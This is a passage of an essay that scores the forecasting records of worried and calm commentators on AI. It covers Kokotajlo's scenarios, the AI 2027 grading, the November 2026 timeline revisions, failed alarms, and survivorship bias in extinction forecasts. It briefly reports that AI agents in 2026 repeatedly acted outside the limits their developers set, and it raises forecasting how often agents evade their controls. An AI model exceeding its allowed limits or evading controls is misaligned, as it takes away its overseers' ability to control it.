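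Todd has an interest in this verdict, since he argued in March 2025 that AI might match humans by 2030. But he also publishes his own forecasting errors. He forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it had solved 94% by September. He also gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027.

People who are alarmed about AI do not always predict its abilities well. In early 2022 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both take the risk of extinction very seriously, discussed the chance that AI could win an Olympiad gold medal by the end of 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* puts Christiano below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. AI Forecast Ledger generously counts Yudkowsky's forecast as a hit. At 16% his Brier score would be 0.71, which is better than Christiano's but much worse than the 0.25 he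 would have scored by guessing 50%.

### Kokotajlo's scenario for 2026

The alarmed side's best-known success is "What 2026 Looks Like", an essay that Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It describes each year from 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) divides the essay's account of the first three years into 35 predictions and grades 19 as totally correct. Going by the figures for each year, another nine were ambiguous or partly correct and seven were wrong. The totally correct share fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024, but accuracy normally falls as forecasts extend further ahead.

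One person assigned these grades, and *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* calls them subjective. The grader changed several after showing them to Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo, though Lifland didn't review or endorse them all.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo's co-author Scott Alexander, lists some of the forecasts Kokotajlo got wrong. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025. Both happened in late 2022, so he underestimated AI's progress at Diplomacy. His clearest mistake in the other direction was to overestimate a harm, because he expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't happen.

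Kokotajlo reviews his 2021 essay in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). The essay holds up well, but that may be why we have heard of it. If many people wrote scenarios in 2021, the most accurate one would attract attention in 2026 even if its author had been partly lucky.

*AI 2027* is a fairer test of Kokotajlo and his colleagues, because it was famous long before anyone could check it. Their predictions were too bold overall. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress on the measures they could quantify had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, which they later raised to about 75%. The scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, but the best real score was 74.5%. It slightly underestimated OpenAI's annualised revenue, predicting $18 billion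 by the end of 2025 when the actual figure was about $20 billion. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, but they published their predictions and results in a spreadsheet that critics can check.

A scenario in which progress runs a quarter or a third too fast is still much closer to what happened than a survey whose median answer was three decades too late. Over the past five years, alarmed forecasters have predicted AI's abilities more accurately than calm ones, although nearly everyone has made large errors.

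### The revisions of November 2026

The same forecasters have changed their dates several times. They moved them back in late 2025. In April 2026, Kokotajlo brought forward his median date for AI that can replace programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). By this he means AI so good at programming that a company would sooner lay off its software engineers than stop using it.

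A larger change came on November 10. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They now expect that, unless people deliberately slow development, a company will have AI in 2027 that can replace the best human AI researchers. Before the update, even Kokotajlo, the boldest of them, gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

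Others moved too. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

The update is partly an admission by the team that it was wrong. Its forecasters are among the most worried people in the field, but this time they had been too calm. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. If METR's estimate is right, that forecast has a Brier score above 0.92, almost as bad as the superforecasters' score on the Olympiad.

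Bregman's subtitle presented the update as showing that the world is "five months ahead of their scariest predictions", but the five months refer to one estimate, of how much AI is accelerating research. On the broader set of measures, progress was still behind *AI 2027* in the latest published comparison.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that people are revising their views too quickly. METR's report is about AI automating AI research, and AI that excels at this might still need data from the outside world before it could beat experts at everything else. METR's figures give no reason to stop expecting that obstacle. Tadepalli also thinks more computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration.

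The November revisions are forecasts, so they shouldn't count for or against anyone yet. It should be clear by the end of 2027 whether they were right. If AI hasn't replaced the best AI researchers by then, and nobody has deliberately slowed its development, calm commentators can fairly count the forecasts as a prominent mistake.

### Alarms that failed or are not yet due

Alarmed speakers have a much weaker record on predicting harm. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continued a piece of text, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive writing on a large scale. Having found no strong evidence of misuse during a staged release, it published the full version that November, and the large-scale misuse it had feared never happened.

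OpenAI's initial decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model was more a precaution than a forecast, and the company said at the time that it wasn't sure the decision was right. A precaution can be sensible even if the harm is unlikely. But OpenAI misjudged how dangerous GPT-2 was, and a fair record should count that against it. The later spread of AI-generated fakes supports the general worry, but not the company's judgement about this model.

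In May 2025 Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. That period ends in May 2030, and even then the word "could" will make the forecast hard to score. Todd reports that there was still no large effect on employment in October 2026, as most forecasters had expected, so the early part of Amodei's range has passed without the damage he described. His more precise prediction, that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025, is among the misses in the Ledger.

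In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) places warnings about AI in a long line of failed predictions. After the First World War, a British prime minister said that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. After the Second, the novelist H. G. Wells wrote that the end of everything we call life was close at hand. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau said the world was moving towards a nuclear war that nothing could prevent. Mueller adds later fears of Japan, China and terrorism, and thinks people who need a cosmic threat have now settled on AI.

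These failures count heavily against anyone who calls a catastrophe certain, but less against someone who calls it possible. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% in every year since Morgenthau wrote, there would still have been a 62% chance of reaching 2026 without one. Mueller also chose these warnings because they had failed. A fuller list would include warnings that proved right, such as engineers' warning about the space shuttle Challenger.

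Some alarms also prove wrong because people act on them. Mueller himself approvingly quotes a newspaper editorial's claim that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If so, the people who warned of a disaster that never came may deserve some of the credit.

Mueller's sharpest point is that forecasts like Evan Hubinger's, which put the chance of extinction within a decade at around 10%, are nearly impossible to prove wrong. If we are all still here in ten years, he writes, the alarmists can announce that they were "90 percent right". He is correct, but a quiet decade would also do little to confirm a calm forecast. After such a decade, a 10% forecast would have a Brier score of 0.01 and a 1% forecast would have a score of 0.0001, both of which are excellent. A reader who began by trusting the two forecasters equally should end up with 48% trust in the first and 52%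 in the second.

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly acted outside the limits their developers had set, and both sides claim these incidents as support.

### Why nobody can score a correct extinction forecast

If a forecast of human extinction comes true, nobody will be left to record it. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late when it comes to AI* (2026) raises this problem in its headline.

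Suppose there are 1,000 worlds like ours, and in each one AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction within ten years. About 100 are destroyed. In each of the other 900, a historian can find that every forecast of extinction has failed. If AI had been perfectly safe, historians in all 1,000 worlds would have found the same. Any living historian will therefore report that such predictions have always been wrong, however large the danger was. This is a survivorship effect, because no historians are left in the worlds where the predictions came true.

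In the calculation above, survival raises the reader's trust in the calm side from 50% to 52%. Some philosophers doubt that survivors can treat their survival as evidence at all, because they could never have observed any other outcome. Either way, the calm side deserves very little credit for having been right about extinction so far.

Survivorship bias can explain a poor track record only for forecasts of extinction or something close to it. Survivors of the Second World War could see that European civilisation had not been wiped out, and people would also survive to record a mass unemployment crisis or a deadly cyberattack. People who fear extinction can therefore be asked to predict, with dates, smaller events that should come first if they are right. They might predict how often AI agents will evade their controls next year, or how much damage the worst incident will do. Calm forecasters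 should answer the same questions, since a claim that AI will stay controllable also implies predictions about next year.

### Speed, scale and direction

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) proposes a way to divide the credit between calm and alarmed speakers. He describes a "superintelligence perspective", which holds that AI will do most of the work of improving AI within a few years, that this will soon produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will then transform the world very quickly. Each of these predictions combines a claim about where AI is heading with a claim about how fast and how far it will go.

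Williams sympathises with what he calls responsible scepticism. A responsible sceptic accepts that AI is improving rapidly and doesn't dismiss it as fancy autocomplete, but expects the feedback loop to be slower, superintelligence to be weaker and more uneven, and society to change more gradually. "AI as Normal Technology", for example, allows that AI may transform society but expects this to take decades. One of Williams's reasons for scepticism is that crazy things rarely happen, so an extraordinary prediction needs extraordinary evidence.

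He then concedes two limits to his own side's case. None of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive, so sceptics have to admit that the other side might be right, and that possibility should weigh heavily in public decisions. The best of those arguments also show at most that the alarmed are wrong about speed and scale, not about direction.

The record supports Williams on ability. People who expected AI to become much more capable were right about the direction, though *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo's team, predicted somewhat faster progress than has occurred. The sceptics' case for slower progress is weaker than it was a year ago, because most forecasts since then have been too slow.

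But "directionally correct" can also excuse almost any failed prediction. According to The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not exist by the end of the twentieth century. He was wrong, and saying in 2026 that he had the right direction replaces his prediction with one that has no date and so can't be tested.

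Predictions about AI's capabilities and predictions about its harms should be judged separately, because someone can be right that AI will become more capable and wrong about the harm. In 2019, OpenAI correctly expected language models to become powerful but was wrong to fear GPT-2.

The speed of AI progress also affects how dangerous it is. If AI takes thirty years to outdo human experts instead of one, researchers have far longer to learn how to control it and governments have time to respond to accidents. So if the sceptics are right about speed, they may also be right about the harm, even though alarmed speakers were right about where the technology was going.
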